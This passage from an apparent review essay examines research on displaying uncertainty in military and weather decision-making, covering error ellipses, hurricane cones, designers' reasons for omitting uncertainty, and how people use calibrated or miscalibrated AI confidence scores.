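Officers who know how uncertain their information is may wait for more. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000) tested this with 120 US Marines, who each worked through three written battle scenarios with maps. The size of an approaching enemy unit was known, a best guess or unknown. The Marines could choose a plan suited to a small enemy unit, a plan suited to a large one, or a plan to wait for more intelligence.

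Marines with less experience working in a command post chose to wait more often as uncertainty increased, while those with more experience waited about equally often at every level of uncertainty. Rank and years of service made no such difference. Neither group took longer to choose when uncertainty was higher.

The researchers describe the experienced Marines as decisive, but the scenarios had no right answers, so the experiment can't show who decided better. Experienced officers may be decisive because they know the same plan works against a small or a large unit, or because they have learned to disregard doubts in a Marine Corps that values quick action. The 62% example suggests that a good officer should sometimes wait and sometimes act, depending on how much harm a delay would do.

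The same report includes a memory experiment in which 28 Marines studied a map for five minutes and then tried to redraw it, including where each enemy unit was expected to be in six hours. Some saw arrows that showed the most likely movement, some saw outlines that covered all the places a unit could reach, and some read a description. Others had to work out the future positions themselves.

Marines who saw arrows remembered the direction of movement better than those who read a description or had no forecast. Outlines also worked better than text. Neither arrows nor outlines helped people remember the exact future positions. Each group had only about seven Marines, so the results are preliminary. St. John and colleagues assumed that better memory would lead to better decisions but did not test this. Many of the Marines suggested using outlines to show what the enemy could do, together with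 arrows to show what it would probably do.

### Weather forecasts

Weather research provides more evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to act as managers of a road-maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salt on the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions overall than people who saw only the forecast temperature. They salted more often when it was necessary and less often when it wasn't.

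A probability helps because the manager can compare it with the costs. If salt costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, the manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. From a forecast of 1°C alone, the manager can't tell whether that chance is 5% or 40%.

Showing probabilities also helped maintain trust. When forecasts were less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on them, but people who saw probabilities were less affected. A forecast of 1°C looks wrong if the road freezes, but if it also gave a 30% chance of freezing, one icy night is no reason to reject it.

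According to Kirschenbaum and colleagues, a 2008 study by Nadav-Greenberg, Joslyn and Taing found that showing uncertainty improved the performance of both novices and professional forecasters.

Weather is a favourable case, however, because the manager finds out by morning whether the road froze, and forecasters can compare years of predictions with what happened. An air-defence crew rarely learns how often contacts marked "62% hostile" were hostile, and an enemy may be trying to make the number wrong.

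### Ranges and cones that people misread

An uncertainty display can mislead people who think it shows something else. Joslyn's group found that some people read a range for tonight's lowest temperature as a forecast of the day's high and low. If the range is −2°C to 4°C, they think the temperature will definitely reach both values.

The hurricane cone on forecast maps causes a similar mistake. It shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go, and it widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead. Many people think the widening means the storm will grow. They may also feel safe just outside the cone, although forecasters have traditionally drawn it to contain the storm's centre only about two-thirds of the time, and the winds extend far beyond the centre.

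*Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) describes the same problem with outlines on maps of other natural disasters, where people treat the area inside the line as the danger zone and places just outside it as safe. It also reports that both experts and novices find intervals hard to use, and that mistakes persist even after extensive instruction.

People can also misjudge how likely each position inside the line is. *Where Are You?*, a study of location displays like those in navigation apps, notes that some people think a value is equally likely to be anywhere within error bars and can't be outside them. If position errors follow a bell curve, the ship is outside a 95% ellipse one time in 20, and a small patch of sea at the centre is 20 times as likely to contain the ship as a patch of the same size at the edge.

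These mistakes matter for an operational picture because military maps already use outlines for other purposes, so a user could mistake an error ellipse for the range of a ship's missiles or the area a formation occupies. Shading that fades from the centre would avoid the hard edge, and Padilla and colleagues report that displays with more detail about the likely values can help. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which people rated fuzziness the most intuitive of six visual signs of uncertainty.

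A display can also animate a series of possible outcomes, for example by showing a ship in a different likely position in each frame. According to research cited by Gardony and colleagues, such animations convey the spread of possible values better than error bars. However, the DST Group's review found static symbols generally more effective than animation for making decisions. Someone who glances at an animation may see only one or two of the outcomes.

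### Why designers leave uncertainty out

Designers rarely show uncertainty even when they have plenty of time to prepare a chart. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts and other data graphics that news, statistical and research organisations had published online. Of these, 449 were meant to let readers draw wider conclusions from the data, but only 14 of those showed uncertainty.

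Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make such graphics. Nearly half had planned or tried to show uncertainty in the previous year and then left it out. Of the 85 who gave reasons for omitting it, 53 did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 40 had no information about the uncertainty, 22 did not know how to calculate it, and 15 did not want the data to seem questionable. She recruited people through Twitter, so her sample probably includes a larger share of people interested in uncertainty than the profession as a whole.

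Military staffs leave uncertainty out for similar reasons. St. John and colleagues wrote that it was "purposefully scrubbed from the picture for simplicity and clarity". Hullman quotes a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point". But she also cites research in which decision-makers usually preferred precise numbers about uncertainty, while their expert advisers preferred to describe it in words.

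Showing uncertainty can clutter the display. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested only one target at a time and warned that several areas of uncertainty could overlap in crowded waters. Summers and colleagues proposed separate layers that users could turn on and off, and planned a filter that would show only reports from sources that met a minimum reliability, such as 70%. But the same threshold applied to identities would hide the aircraft with a 62% chance of being hostile, even though a further check could be especially useful in that case. The Tactical Awareness Kit test suggests that hiding details until the user asks for them has a similar weakness. A better compromise might be to display the uncertainty automatically when a user selects a target.

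The experiments provide little evidence that showing uncertainty slows decisions. The submarine officers and the air traffic operators took no longer when the display showed more about the uncertainty, and the Marines took no longer to choose when they knew less about the enemy. All three findings come from small or simplified tests. Less experienced Marines did choose to wait more often, which delays action, but waiting may be the right decision.

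Joslyn and LeClerc's results suggest that admitting uncertainty can increase a forecaster's authority. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found more mixed results when they compared numbers with words such as "unlikely". When a forecaster gave an event a low probability, people thought the forecaster more credible for having used a number if the event happened, but preferred words if it did not. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

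Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability less clearly. "Probably hostile" sounds like advice to prepare for an attack, whereas "62% hostile" leaves more of the decision to the officer. A designer who wants users to weigh the losses themselves therefore has a reason to use numbers.

Missing data is a harder problem than any of these worries, because many trackers do not keep alternative possibilities that a designer could show.

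### Confidence scores beside AI advice

An AI system can show a confidence score with each answer, such as "enemy vehicle, 80%". Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support. People who saw the AI's confidence followed its answers more when they were right and less when they were wrong. Detailed explanations did not immediately change how much people relied on the AI.

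*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a different pattern when people answered questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, but explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of explanation. People can check a specific piece of evidence more easily than a general account of the AI's reasoning. The equivalent for an operational picture would be to show which radar or IFF reply supported a label.

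People may also ignore individual confidence scores when they know an AI's overall accuracy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which confidence percentages had little effect on how much people relied on the AI when they also knew how accurate it was in general. The air-defence crew made the same mistake when it relied on its aid's average accuracy in both quiet and crowded airspace.

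Good confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their joint decisions with it. The study itself improved decisions by adding a correction based on prospect theory, according to which people making risky choices tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. But if such a correction changes the number on the screen, that number is no longer the real probability, and an officer who used it to compare losses would get the wrong answer.

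### When the scores are wrong

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. AI systems often miss this standard, usually because they are overconfident. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used one simulated assistant with accurate scores and another whose scores were generally too high. Based on the paper's formula, answers the second assistant marked 95% would be right only about 80% of the time on average.

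That gap can change a decision. In the example with N at 300 and D at 10, if the aircraft is 95% likely to be hostile, firing has an expected loss of 15, compared with 21 for taking another reading. At 80%, the expected losses are 60 and 24. A crew that believed a displayed 95% when the true probability was 80% would fire when it should have taken another reading, even though it reasoned correctly from the displayed number.

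Exaggerated confidence can help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This is plausible where people would otherwise reject good advice. Exaggerating confidence would be dangerous in a weapon system, because it makes the cases that need checking look like those that do not.

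With enough feedback, people can learn to correct the scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common on a screen. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence score could help. Each person made 50 judgements and was told after each one whether they were correct. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers varied how its scores related to its accuracy.

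| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 | Correct judgements, last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people used scores that were too high or too low as well as they used standard ones. The reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

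Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how accurate a person thinks the AI is (v) when it reports a confidence of c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its scores. People adjust both after each answer. The average starting values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with these values would expect the AI to be right about 89% of the time when it reported 90%, 65% when it reported 50%, and 41% when it reported 20%. On these figures, new users are most likely to overtrust an AI when its score is low. People varied widely, so these averages don't describe most individuals.

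The experiment made learning unusually easy. A perfect observer could have used the scores to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, and people received immediate feedback, which users of an operational picture seldom get. The scores' errors also followed the same pattern throughout the experiment, whereas heavy jamming or a software update could suddenly change it in operational use.

Deception could even produce something like the reversed scores. If an enemy aircraft copies an airliner's transponder replies and route, the software may label it "civilian" with a higher confidence score than it gives a real airliner with a faulty transponder. The score would then be highest for the aircraft that the crew most needed to question, and a user who had found high scores reliable during months without deception would have no reason to doubt it.
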